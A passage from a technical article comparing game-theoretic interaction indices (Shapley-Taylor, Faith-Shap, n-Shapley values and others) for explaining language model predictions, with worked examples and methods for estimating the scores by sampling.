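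The uniqueness proof derives the same shares from the axioms. The dummy axiom assigns zero to groups that contain a player outside T, and the interaction distribution axiom assigns zero to proper subsets of T smaller than k. If T is smaller than k, only T is left, and by efficiency it gets the whole unit. Otherwise the C(t, k) subsets of size k are left, and by symmetry they share the unit equally.

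The second half of the name refers to the Taylor series, which rebuilds a function from its derivatives at one point. Keep each word of the prompt independently with probability x, and let g(x) be the expected value of v. At x = 0 the prompt is empty and at x = 1 it is complete. For "not just good",

g(x) = 1.5x − 3x² + 4x³.

The coefficient 1.5 is the sum of the three solo effects, −3 is the sum of the pairs' Möbius coefficients, and 4 is the coefficient of the triple. These are the terms of the full Taylor series around x = 0. With a maximum order of 2, the series keeps the first-order term, 1.5, and combines the other terms into a remainder, which at x = 1 equals −3 + 4 = 1. This remainder is the sum of the three pairs' Shapley-Taylor scores.

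Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that this holds in general and for each group separately. Let D(x) be the expected discrete derivative of a group S of size k when every other word is present with probability x. The score of S is its part of the remainder,

I(S) = ∫ k(1 − x)^(k − 1) D(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1.

For "not" and "good", D(x) = −3 + 4x and the weight is 2(1 − x), which gives −3 + 4/3, again about −1.67. The weight is greatest at x = 0 and falls to zero at x = 1, so the score depends more on prompts missing most other words than on nearly complete ones.

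### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

Tsai and colleagues begin with a different property of the Shapley values, which are the coefficients of a best linear approximation to the game. They extend the approximation from single players to groups. The scores should predict the value of any coalition S as the sum of the scores of all the groups inside it, so one chooses them to minimise

Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ I(L) ]²,

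where the outer sum runs over all coalitions, the inner sum runs over the subsets L of S with at most k members (including the empty set), and μ(S) is the importance of fitting coalition S well. An approximation is the most we can ask for when k is smaller than n, because there are more coalitions than scores.

Every choice of weights gives a different index, and Tsai and colleagues work out what each axiom demands of them. Linearity holds for any weights. Symmetry holds exactly when the weight depends only on the size of the coalition. Efficiency holds exactly when the empty and the full coalition have infinite weight, which means that the scores must reproduce these two values without error. Once dummy is added, a single set of weights is left, and it is the same one that produces the Shapley values:

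μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ], for s from 1 to n − 1.

In a prompt of ten words, a coalition of one or nine words has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. But there are 252 five-word coalitions, and together they have 36% as much weight as the ten one-word coalitions combined.

The solution is the Faith-Shap index:

I(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k − s) × [s/(k + s)] × C(k, s) × Σ [ C(t − 1, k) / C(t + k − 1, k + s) ] × a(T),

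where the sum runs over every set T that contains S and has more than k members. Each group keeps its own Möbius coefficient in full. The coefficients of sets that are too large to have a score spill over onto their subsets, with signs that alternate by size: positive for groups of k players, negative for groups of k − 1, positive again for k − 2. With a maximum order of 2, a set of size t gives

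6/[t(t + 1)] to each pair and −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] to each single player.

For a set of three, these shares are 1/2 and −1/6.

Faith-Shap's negative shares improve the fit. In the unanimity game of three words, the value is 1 if all three words are present and 0 otherwise. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each word 0, so it predicts 1/3 for any two words and 0 for one word. Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/2 and each word −1/6, so it predicts 1/2 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 1/6 for two words and −1/6 for one word. Both indices are exact for the empty and the full prompt. Over the other six coalitions, which have equal weight when n = 3, the sum of squared errors is 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap.

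The Faith-Banzhaf index solves the same problem with equal weights for all coalitions. Tsai and colleagues prove that, for three or more players, it is the only index of this regression type that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and the group version of 2-efficiency. They note that it had already appeared in other guises in work by Hammer and Holzman and by Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens on approximating set functions. Its formula is

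I(S) = a(S) + (−1)^(k − s) × Σ (1/2)^(t − s) × C(t − s − 1, k − s) × a(T),

with the sum over the same sets T as before. Groups of exactly k players get their ordinary Banzhaf interaction, while smaller groups get something new.

Faith-Banzhaf does not use infinite weights, so its fit does not have to be exact for the full prompt. In the unanimity game of three words, its scores are 1/2 for each pair, −1/4 for each word and 1/8 for the empty set. These scores predict 7/8 for the full prompt instead of 1, and all eight predictions are off by 1/8. Faith-Shap is exact for the full prompt, which is the one the user wrote, so its errors fall on other subsets of the words.

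### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg restore efficiency by correcting the Shapley interaction index instead of replacing it. The "n" in the name of their index is the maximum order, here written k. If k is 2, each pair keeps its Shapley interaction score, and each single player gets its Shapley value minus half of all its pair interactions:

I(i) = φ(i) − ½ Σ I(i, j), summed over all other players j.

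The Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅). Subtracting half of each pair's interaction from each member's value and adding the full interaction back as the pair's score leaves this total unchanged. Lundberg and colleagues used this two-player case earlier and called the results Shapley interaction values.

For larger k, the definition starts from the Shapley values and raises the maximum order one step at a time. At order k, each group of k players gets its Shapley interaction index. Each smaller group S, of size s, keeps its score from order k − 1 and adds the Shapley interactions of all groups of k players that contain it, multiplied by the Bernoulli number B₍ₖ₋ₛ₎. The Bernoulli numbers, starting from B₀, are 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. These multipliers keep the total correct at every step. With k = 2, a set of size t > 2 gives 1/(t − 1) to each pair and 1/t − 1/2 to each single player.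 These shares match Faith-Shap's for t = 3 but differ for larger sets.

The Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values all equal the Shapley value when k is 1 and the Möbius coefficients when k is n. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove that if a model's output is a sum of terms that each involve at most k features, all three indices recover those terms. The indices thus differ only in how they handle joint effects of more than k features, which the explanation cannot show. This result holds only if missing features are replaced independently of the present ones, or if the features are statistically independent.

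### The indices side by side

Suppose that four words have a joint effect of 1 and no other effects, and that the explanation stops at pairs. The indices then give these scores:

| Index | Each of the 6 pairs | Each of the 4 words | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | −1/5 | 1 |
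| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| n-Shapley values | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1 |

(Faith-Banzhaf also gives 3/16 to the empty set.)

Tsai and colleagues compare the first five indices by the axioms they satisfy. The row for n-Shapley values follows from Bordt and von Luxburg's definition. "Efficiency" here means efficiency for groups, and "best fit" means that the scores solve a weighted regression of the kind just described.

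| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | 2-efficiency | Recursive axiom | Interaction distribution | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
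| n-Shapley values | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

For pairs at maximum order 2, each of these indices is a weighted average of the function D(x) from the Taylor series, where x is the probability that the other words are present. The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values weight all x equally, while the Banzhaf interaction index and Faith-Banzhaf use only x = 1/2. Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − x), which gives more weight to prompts with few of the other words present. Faith-Shap uses 6x(1 − x), which gives more weight to prompts with about half of them present. In "not just good" there is only one other word, so D(x) is a straight line and every weighting that is symmetric around 1/2 gives −1. Shapley-Taylor's weighting is not symmetric, and it gives −1.67. In longer prompts D(x) can be curved, so the symmetric weightings can also give different values from one another.

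### Objections and replies

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions because it lacks efficiency. If n words have a joint effect of 1 and no other effects, each pair gets a score of 1/(n − 1). The pair scores then add up to n/2, which for twenty words is ten times the joint effect. Tsai and colleagues add that the single-player scores already add up to the total, so the scores for larger groups would have to sum to zero for efficiency to hold.

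Gevaert and Saeys answer that the index was never meant to divide the total. In game theory, players receive their Shapley values as payment, and it would make no sense to pay two players individually and then pay them again as a pair. The interactions are additional information about which groups work well together. This reply is convincing for reading single scores or comparing pairs. It doesn't help someone who wants to say what percentage of the output comes from interactions. Gevaert and Saeys accept that efficiency for groups may suit machine learning better, because the separate and joint effects there are distinct parts of a function.

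Dhamdhere and colleagues also object that a feature can get a negative score even though it never lowers the output. In their example, each of three features adds 1 to the output and all three together add a further c. Subtracting the Shapley interactions from the Shapley values, as n-Shapley values do, gives each feature 1 − c/6, which is negative for c above 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its own definition leads to 1 − c/6.) The Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature 1. The criticism applies equally to Faith-Shap, which came later and also gives 1 − c/6. Defenders of Faith-Shap can reply that the negative score is a regression coefficient that offsets the positive scores of the pairs. On that reading, a negative score for a word is not evidence that the word lowers the output.

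Tsai and colleagues criticize the recursive axiom for a different reason. They consider it less natural than the original Shapley axioms because it mainly serves to make the index unique. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal had already replaced it with an axiom about partnerships, which Gevaert and Saeys adopt. A group is a partnership if its members change the score only when all of them are present, like "green" and "hand" when the score is for the meaning "beginner". The axiom requires the interaction within a partnership to equal the score that the partnership would get as a single player. This requirement is reasonable and leads to the same index. Every subset of T is a partnership in T's unanimity game, so it counts as one player alongside the t − s others and receives an equal share, 1/(t − s + 1).

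Tsai and colleagues argue that the interaction distribution axiom favours the largest groups too much. A smaller group's score depends only on what its members do when no other player is present, and the groups of size k receive everything else. Dhamdhere and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the top scores mix effects of size k with larger ones, and that raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. The index's scores for groups smaller than k have a plain meaning and stay the same as k rises. This is an advantage over Faith-Shap, where the score of a single word can change when one decides to report triples as well as pairs.

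The Shapley-Taylor index has a further problem when applied to language models. If the explanation stops at pairs, a single word's score compares the model's output on a prompt containing only that word with its output on a prompt containing no words. These coalitions have the most masking, so the model's output on them is least likely to reflect how it handles ordinary text. The score is simple to interpret, but it is less useful if these two outputs are erratic.

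Faith-Shap requires its scores to solve a weighted regression. This requirement singles out one index, just as the recursive and interaction distribution axioms do, and without it the Shapley-Taylor index and n-Shapley values satisfy the same four axioms. Tsai and colleagues present Faith-Shap as the natural extension of the Shapley value because it needs no further axiom of this kind, but that holds only if the regression requirement is not counted as one. A better reason for the requirement is that scores meant to predict the model's output on other coalitions should be fitted for that purpose. Even so, the fit is the best one only under weights that the axioms dictate, and these need not match the coalitions that the user cares about. The single-word scores are also harder to interpret than those of the other indices. Fumagalli and colleagues point out in *SHAP-IQ* that, for groups below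 the maximum order, nobody has found a simple formula that expresses the Faith-Shap score in terms of discrete derivatives.

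## Why the indices disagree about which interactions exist

Whether two words appear to interact can depend on the choice of index. Suppose a review contains three words of praise, "funny, moving, original", and a model returns 1 if at least two of them are present and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a majority game, and Dhamdhere and colleagues used it to argue against the Shapley interaction index.

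### Any two words out of three

A single word scores 0, so its Möbius coefficient is 0. Any two words together score 1, so each pair has a coefficient of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The coefficients of the three pairs add up to 3, but the whole review scores only 1, so the coefficient of the triple is 1 − 3 = −2.

If the explanation stops at pairs, that −2 must be assigned to the pairs, the words, or both. The Shapley-Taylor index divides all of it equally among the three pairs, so each pair scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and each word scores 0.

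Faith-Shap's closed form gives each pair a share of 1/2 in the triple's coefficient and each word a share of −1/6. Each pair therefore scores 1 + (1/2)(−2) = 0, and each word scores 0 + (−1/6)(−2) = 1/3. The other indices also give the pairs 0:

| Index | Each word | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/3 | 0 |
| n-Shapley values | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 0 |
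| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/2 | 0 |

A user will conclude from the first row that the words matter only in pairs, or from the second that each word adds a third and no two interact.

The zeros are averages of two opposite effects. When the third word is absent, a pair completes the majority and its discrete derivative is 1. When the third word is present, either member of the pair is enough to complete it, and the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Five of the indices weight the two contexts equally. Shapley-Taylor gives twice as much weight to the context without the third word, so its value is (2 × 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

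Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the Shapley-Taylor answer the reasonable one, because a majority function is "all about interaction". They also point out that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 in larger majority games. If m players make a majority, a pair's derivative is 1 when m − 2 others are present, −1 when m − 1 others are present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, so the positive and negative derivatives always cancel.

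They also call the index's value of −2 for the triple non-intuitive, but this is the triple's Möbius coefficient, and Shapley-Taylor also gives −2 once the maximum order is 3. The zeros are harder to defend because, although 0 correctly describes whether a pair helps or hinders on balance, a reader will probably take it to mean that the words act independently.

### Where each index puts the larger effects

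The indices disagree less about the three features that each add 1 and together add a further c, because they all give the interaction the same sign. No pair has an effect of its own, so the pair scores come entirely from the triple. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3, as Dhamdhere and colleagues expected, and these scores add up to c. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give each pair c/2, which adds up to 3c/2, but Faith-Shap lowers the single-feature scores to compensate.

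In a three-player game, a pair's score depends on its own Möbius coefficient, b, and the triple's, c. Shapley-Taylor gives the pair b + c/3, and the other five indices give it b + c/2. When b is positive, the two scores have opposite signs if c lies between −3b and −2b. The majority game, with b = 1 and c = −2, is at one edge of that range. In "not just good", b is −3 and c is 4, so the scores are −1.67 and −1, which differ only in size.

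Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, describe attribution methods by how they distribute *synergies*, or effects that belong to one exact group of features. On this view, the indices all start from the same Möbius coefficients. Efficient indices such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap assign each coefficient up to the maximum order to its own group, so they disagree only about how to distribute the effects of larger groups. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices also give part of each pair's coefficient to its individual words, so their single-word scores can differ from the others even when larger groups have no effects.

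The pair scores coincide if no effect involves more than two players. This follows from an identity given by Gevaert and Saeys, in which the discrete derivative of a pair S in the presence of other players R is the sum of a(S ∪ L) over all subsets L of R. Without effects above order 2, only the term for the empty L remains, so the derivative equals a(S) in every context, and so does any average of the derivatives. For "not good", all six indices therefore give the pair −3, although "good" alone scores 2 under Shapley-Taylor and 0.5 under the Shapley interaction index.

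If two indices give the same pair different exact scores, using the same masking and scored output, the model must have effects involving three or more players. *GRANITE* (2026) separates disagreement due to masking from disagreement due to the treatment of higher-order effects. Agreement between indices doesn't rule out such effects. In the majority game, five indices all give every pair a score of 0, although the game has a three-way coefficient of −2.

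### A game of eleven players

Tsai and colleagues built a larger game to show what can go wrong with Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each participant adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair lowers it by p on average because the two may fail to cooperate. A group of s people therefore earns s − p·s(s − 1)/2 if s is at least 2, and nothing otherwise. Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about −p.

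At p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. The Shapley interaction index gives each person 0.5 and each pair 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, so by that index people appear to work better together.

We can trace these pair scores to the contexts behind them. Two people alone earn 1.9 and one person earns nothing, so a pair's derivative is 1.9 when nobody else takes part. With one other person present, it is 2.7 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.1. From two others onwards, only the cost of poor cooperation is left, and the derivative is −0.1. The indices weight these contexts as follows:

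| | Nobody else | One other | Two or more others | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | 1 | 9 | 502 | |
| Pair's derivative | +1.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | |
| Weight, Shapley-Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | 65.5% | +0.100 |
| Weight, Shapley interaction | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Weight, Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | 87.3% | −0.091 |
| Weight, Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% | −0.114 |

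The derivative is positive in only one of 512 contexts, but Shapley-Taylor gives that context enough weight to make the whole score positive.

At p = 0.2 the result is worse. All eleven people together earn 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair. These scores satisfy efficiency, but they imply that every group earns nothing, even though a group of five or six earns 3.

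Tsai and colleagues' second game reverses the signs. Eleven members of a family can each take on a wind turbine, and each additional turbine costs less to build than the one before. The family already owns one turbine, so a member who acts alone pays nothing. A pair's derivative is negative when nobody else takes on a turbine and positive in the other 511 contexts. Shapley-Taylor gives the pair −0.29, the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12, and Faith-Shap gives +0.07.

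Both games put their exception in the smallest groups, where Shapley-Taylor is most sensitive, so it was bound to do badly. An exception among the largest groups would favour a different index. For a pair of players in a game of eleven, the context in which the other nine are all present has a weight of 10% in the Shapley interaction index, 4.5% in Faith-Shap and 1.8% in Shapley-Taylor. This is some reason to prefer the Shapley interaction index for studying what two words do in a nearly complete prompt.

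### The "blown away" review

Tsai and colleagues also compared the indices on BERT, a language model from 2018, which they had trained to classify film reviews. One review reads: "I still remember watching Satya for the first time. I was completely blown away." The value function was the predicted probability that the review is positive, which was 0.994 for the full text, and they deleted the absent words. These are the five pairs with the largest scores under each index:

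| Rank | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blown, away: 0.293 | blown, away: 0.345 | blown, away: 0.318 |
| 2 | remember, blown: −0.158 | the, first: 0.191 | was, remember: 0.237 |
| 3 | time, away: −0.127 | time, first: 0.182 | remember, blown: −0.180 |
| 4 | completely, away: −0.101 | watching, for: −0.169 | time, Satya: −0.167 |
| 5 | Satya, time: −0.091 | time, away: −0.167 | the, first: 0.144 |

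All three indices put "blown" and "away" first, with similar scores. Below that, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor share only one other pair. "The" and "first" come second under Shapley-Taylor, but their score is not among Faith-Shap's fifteen largest, the smallest of which is 0.049. The indices disagree here about size and rank, but in the longer lists that Tsai and colleagues print, every pair that appears under more than one of these indices has the same sign in each.

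Part of the difference may come from estimation. Tsai and colleagues used 4,000 samples for each review. They fitted Faith-Shap with Lasso, a regression that pushes small scores towards zero, and estimated the other two indices by averaging over random orderings. In a separate test on 15-word reviews, each estimate reached a typical error of about 0.03 within 4,000 model calls. An error of that size could easily reorder the lower ranks, but it probably doesn't explain the gap for "the" and "first". The table for the Shapley interaction index also mistakenly lists the pair "was" and "remember" twice, at 0.237 and −0.074, although a pair can have only one score.

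Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, gives a very different ranking. It treats the input as continuous and integrates the model's second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, so it uses outputs at intermediate points that match no coalition. Its highest score, 4.759, is for a full stop paired with a full stop, followed by "was" with a full stop. The first pair of two different words, "blown" and "away", ranks seventh. Elsewhere in their results, Tsai and colleagues also found that the method ranked punctuation and words paired with themselves highly.

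Tsai and colleagues print ranked lists of interactions for five reviews, and the three Shapley indices share the top pair in four of them. In the fifth, the Shapley interaction index ranks "tried" and "watch" (−0.365) above "appalling" and "waste" (0.293), which the other two rank first. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants the strongest interaction. But Tsai and colleagues chose these reviews because their interactions were interesting, and indices agree more easily when one pair dominates than when there are several weak ones.

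Nobody seems to have measured how often the indices agree on current generative models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier paper had evaluated all types of input explanation in one framework. Those types are explanations by single tokens, token pairs and longer spans. Comparing several indices on the same pairs is an even narrower task. For single-feature scores, *Dimensions of Power* (2026) reports a pattern like the one in the "blown away" review. In a small disease classifier, the Shapley value and the Owen value, a variant for grouped players, rank the symptoms differently. The paper notes that two indices can agree on which few symptoms matter and still disagree on their order.

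### Choosing an index for a purpose

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list more than a dozen axioms from the literature and observe that no method satisfies all of them. Different combinations of axioms single out different methods, so they conclude that researchers have to say what an explanation is for before choosing a method. Gevaert and Saeys note that even methods built on the same axioms can contradict each other in practice, and they regard how to choose a method objectively as an open problem.

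For some questions, the choice of index is fairly clear. The Möbius coefficient measures what two words do together when the rest of the prompt is missing. The Shapley interaction index better summarizes what they do together across prompts of every length. Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf are suited to predicting the output after words are deleted. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values can each divide the output into parts that add up. Muschalik and colleagues recommend n-Shapley values as the default for their software, but tell users to match the index to the application.

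A common question is whether two words are redundant in the prompt as written. We can answer it without an index by computing the words' discrete derivative with all the other words present, which takes four model calls. For any two words of the majority review, this derivative is −1, which correctly shows that each makes the other unnecessary when the third is present. None of the six indices equals this value when the explanation is limited to pairs.

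If the index is chosen by purpose, someone who wants to show that a model relies on interactions can compute several indices and then find a purpose that justifies the one with the most striking result. In the majority game, that person could defend a value of either 1/3 or 0. Naming the purpose and the index before running the model would prevent this.

### Choosing by faithfulness

Tsai and colleagues would choose the index whose scores best predict the model's output on coalitions. This criterion seems more objective because we can measure the errors. In the majority game, the squared errors sum to 2/3 for Faith-Shap and 4/3 for Shapley-Taylor, the same 1:2 ratio as in the unanimity game of three words.

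But "best" depends on how we weight the coalitions, and Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf each minimize error under their own weighting. Faith-Banzhaf is off by 1/4 on each of the eight coalitions, so its squared errors sum to 1/2, which is less than Faith-Shap's total when all eight count equally. Faith-Shap is better if the scores must match the full review exactly. If we count only coalitions of at most one word, Shapley-Taylor has no error.

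Published comparisons also score Faith-Shap on a measure it is designed to optimise, so a high score is not independent evidence for the index. Muschalik and colleagues measured faithfulness with a version of R², the share of variation that an explanation accounts for, using Faith-Shap's weights for the partial coalitions. They note that Faith-Shap is optimised for this metric, and that n-Shapley values optimise a slightly different one, whose weights change with the order. Faith-Shap improved with every increase in the maximum order, while Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values did not always improve. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which explains how a model's training settings affect its performance, uses Faith-Shap because it optimises the faithfulness measure by definition.

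Some of Muschalik and colleagues' results do not depend on this advantage. In their applications, adding pair scores to single scores greatly improved the fit, including for n-Shapley values. A fair comparison would test every index on the same coalitions, chosen to match the intended use, such as all prompts with one or two words deleted.

Even a well-chosen test measures only how well an explanation predicts the output. In the majority game, the most faithful explanation of order 2 has no interactions between words, although the output depends only on how many words occur together. The explanation's errors are the only sign that something is missing, so Faith-Shap scores are much more informative when the fit is reported with them.

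### Reporting every coefficient or raising the order

Reporting all the Möbius coefficients avoids the choice of index, since they determine every index. For three words this means seven numbers. For the eleven-player game it means 2,036 non-zero coefficients out of 2,047. They are 1.9 for each pair, −3 for each triple, 4 for each group of four, and so on up to −11 for the whole group. Almost all of them are non-zero only because one person alone earns nothing instead of 1. The game's rule fits in one sentence, but the table of coefficients is too long to be readable, and the largest in absolute value is twice the total payoff of 5.5. Full reporting works well only when most coefficients are close to zero. Muschalik and colleagues warn that too many interactions can overload users and lead them to misread explanations.

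Raising the maximum order can make the efficient indices agree, but it lengthens the explanation. At order 3, they all assign 1 to each pair and −2 to the triple in the majority game. The "blown away" review has 14 words, so it needs 105 scores at order 2 and 469 at order 3. In the eleven-player game, the indices would continue to differ until the maximum order reached eleven.

Raising the order can also change scores the user has already seen. In the majority game, when the order goes from 2 to 3, Faith-Shap's score for each word falls from 1/3 to 0 and its score for each pair rises from 0 to 1, so an interaction appears because a setting in the explanation software changed. Shapley-Taylor's word scores stay at 0, and its pair scores rise from 1/3 to 1.

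Interactions among many features are also difficult to estimate when the value function is an average over random replacements. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with between 100 and 1,000,000 samples on a checkerboard function, whose only effect is a single interaction among k features. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could detect a seven-way interaction only without measuring it precisely. With too few samples, false effects appeared at lower orders. A fixed baseline and a deterministic output would avoid this source of error, but not the growth in the number of scores.

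Comparing indices need not require extra model calls, because the values of v used to compute one index can also be used to compute the others. Thies and colleagues can extract up to ten indices from a single stand-in model fitted to sampled coalitions. A researcher could publish Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores side by side. If a pair's two scores had opposite signs, the researcher could also report the pair's average derivative for each number of other words present, which would show where the interaction changes sign.

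## Estimating the scores by sampling and regression

An exact interaction score needs the model's output on every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added word. The number of scores is a separate cost, which depends on the size of the groups as well as the length of the prompt:

| Words | Coalitions | Pairs | Triples | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 105 | 455 | 3,003 |
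| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75,287,520 |

At ten model calls a second, running the model on every coalition of words in a 20-word prompt takes 29 hours, and doing so for a 100-word prompt is infeasible. Sampling coalitions reduces the number of model calls but not the number of scores, and 75 million scores are too many for anyone to read.

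### Permutation sampling

The Shapley-Taylor score of a pair is the average of its discrete derivatives over all orderings of the words. Permutation sampling estimates this score by averaging over a random sample of these orderings. For the Shapley interaction index, only orderings that put the two words next to each other count, because the index treats the pair as a single player. In "not just good", the ordering "just, not, good" gives a derivative of 1 for "not" and "good", while "not, just, good" is not used for that pair.

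Both averages converge slowly to the exact index. Halving the typical error of either takes about four times as many orderings. An ordering of 15 words has 14 neighbouring pairs, so it updates only 14 of the 105 Shapley interaction scores. This takes 28 model calls: 14 for the coalitions that form as the words are added, and 14 for those in which the second word of a pair is added without the first. For triples, an ordering updates 13 of the 455 scores. For Shapley-Taylor, each ordering gives a derivative for every pair but takes up to 119 calls.

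Shapley-Taylor scores below the maximum order are Möbius coefficients, so they need no sampling. With a maximum order of 2, computing the scores of 15 single words takes 16 calls.

### Reusing every coalition

Permutation sampling wastes information. The output for "just good" belongs in the scores of all three pairs in "not just good", whatever the ordering. In general, v(T) appears in exactly one discrete derivative of a group S, the one whose context consists of the members of T outside S. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues use this to write an index as a single sum over all coalitions:

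I(S) = Σ (−1)^(s − |S ∩ T|) × m(s, |T \ S|) × [v(T) − v(∅)],

where m(s, r) is the weight that the index gives to a context of r players. For pairs in a three-word prompt, the Shapley interaction index has m = 1/2 throughout. The value of "just good", which is 2, therefore adds 1 to the score of "just" and "good" and subtracts 1 from the scores of the other two pairs.

SHAP-IQ estimates the sum by drawing coalitions with known probabilities, dividing each term by the probability of its coalition, and averaging the results. Each model call updates every score. If enough calls are available, the method evaluates all the smallest and largest coalitions and samples only those in between. For 15 words, 242 calls cover every coalition that contains at most two words or lacks at most two.

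The estimates are right on average for any number of samples and converge to the exact index. Their spread gives an estimate of their error, which helps decide whether a small interaction is real. The method works for any index with known weights m, so for Faith-Shap it covers only groups of the maximum order.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews of 14 words each, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It was more accurate than permutation sampling for the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices, but less accurate than regression for Faith-Shap. On synthetic games with 30 players, it was also more accurate than regression, and they concluded that no method is best in every case. Their estimates of n-Shapley values up to order 4 were more accurate when they left out the random sample and used only the coalitions that SHAP-IQ had evaluated exhaustively. Leaving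 out the sample biases the estimates, so sampling noise must have caused more error than ignoring the middle-sized coalitions did.

### Why triples are so noisy

Thies and colleagues showed in 2026 how fast this noise grows. Suppose that the sampler picks a coalition size at random and then a random coalition of that size. For the Shapley interaction index, the variance of the estimate for a group of s players, with s at least 2, is at most a constant times

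B² × n^(s − 1) / K,

where B is the largest absolute value of v, K is the number of samples, and the constant depends only on s. For single players, log n takes the place of n^(s − 1). If a prompt doubles in length, keeping the same bound on the variance takes twice as many samples for pairs and four times as many for triples.

The growth comes from coalitions that the sampler rarely draws but that have a large weight in the index. For a triple in a 100-word prompt, the index gives 1/98 of its weight to the context in which no other word is present. The coalition of just those three words is one of 161,700 three-word coalitions, and the sampler draws it about once in 16 million attempts. To compensate, the estimator multiplies its output by 166,650. With 10,000 samples, a single draw of this coalition shifts the triple's score by almost 17 times the output, while the equivalent draw for a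 pair shifts the pair's score by half the output.

About 200 of the 10,000 samples will contain exactly three words or lack exactly three. Each of these can give one triple a huge score by chance, and a list of the strongest interactions would then consist mostly of such sampling errors. Running every coalition of these two sizes would prevent this, but takes 323,400 model calls.

Thies and colleagues prove that the rate cannot be improved in general, using a game in which every coalition has a value of 1 and every interaction is therefore zero. With 100 players and 10,000 samples, their variance formula gives a standard error of 0.15 for a pair and 0.76 for a triple. Subtracting v(∅) first, as SHAP-IQ does, removes the error in this game but hardly helps in one where any single word is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1.

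The bound depends on the index and on the sampling. For the Banzhaf interaction index, the variance grows only with the square root of n at a fixed order. For one triple chosen in advance, sampling coalitions according to that triple's own weights keeps the variance below 64B²/K for any prompt length. The n² for triples comes from estimating all of them from the same coalitions. Thies and colleagues use sample reuse to correct another estimate in their method ProxySHAP. They recommend reuse mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when K is much larger than n^(k − 1) for a maximum order k. For triples in a 100-word prompt, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 calls.

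### Sampled regression for Faith-Shap

Faith-Shap scores are the solution of a weighted regression over all coalitions, so they can be estimated by running the same regression on a sample of coalitions. Tsai and colleagues draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to the regression weights. They choose the scores that minimise the average squared error on the sample while matching the values of the empty and full prompts exactly. Each sampled coalition gives one equation involving the scores of all the groups inside it.

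If the game has no effects above the maximum order, this regression gives the exact index once the sample contains enough different coalitions for the equations to have only one solution. SHAP-IQ would still give noisy scores for the same game. In other games, the regression's error comes from the effects that the explanation cannot represent, which are often much smaller than the output.

The difficulty with regression is the number of scores it has to estimate. An explanation of order 2 has 120 scores for 15 words and 5,050 for 100 words, and an explanation of order 3 has 166,750 for 100 words. The sample has to contain at least about as many coalitions as there are scores, and the time needed to solve the equations grows with the square of the number of scores. The regression also has to fit all the scores together, while SHAP-IQ can estimate a few chosen scores.

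Without a penalty on the scores, the regression converges to exact Faith-Shap as the sample approaches all 2ⁿ coalitions. For smaller samples, *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) applies an earlier theorem by Musco and Witter. If the sampler favours the coalitions that most influence the fit, a sample somewhat larger than the number of scores gives, with high probability, a total squared error close to the smallest possible. This guarantee applies to the predictions, so individual scores can still be wrong.

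### The test on 15-word reviews

Tsai and colleagues measured how many model calls each index needs in practice. They took 50 film reviews of 15 words, ran BERT on all 32,768 coalitions of each to get exact pair scores, and repeated every estimate with 20 random seeds. These are the average numbers of calls after which the mean squared error of the pair scores fell below 0.001, with the results for a bank marketing dataset of 17 features alongside:

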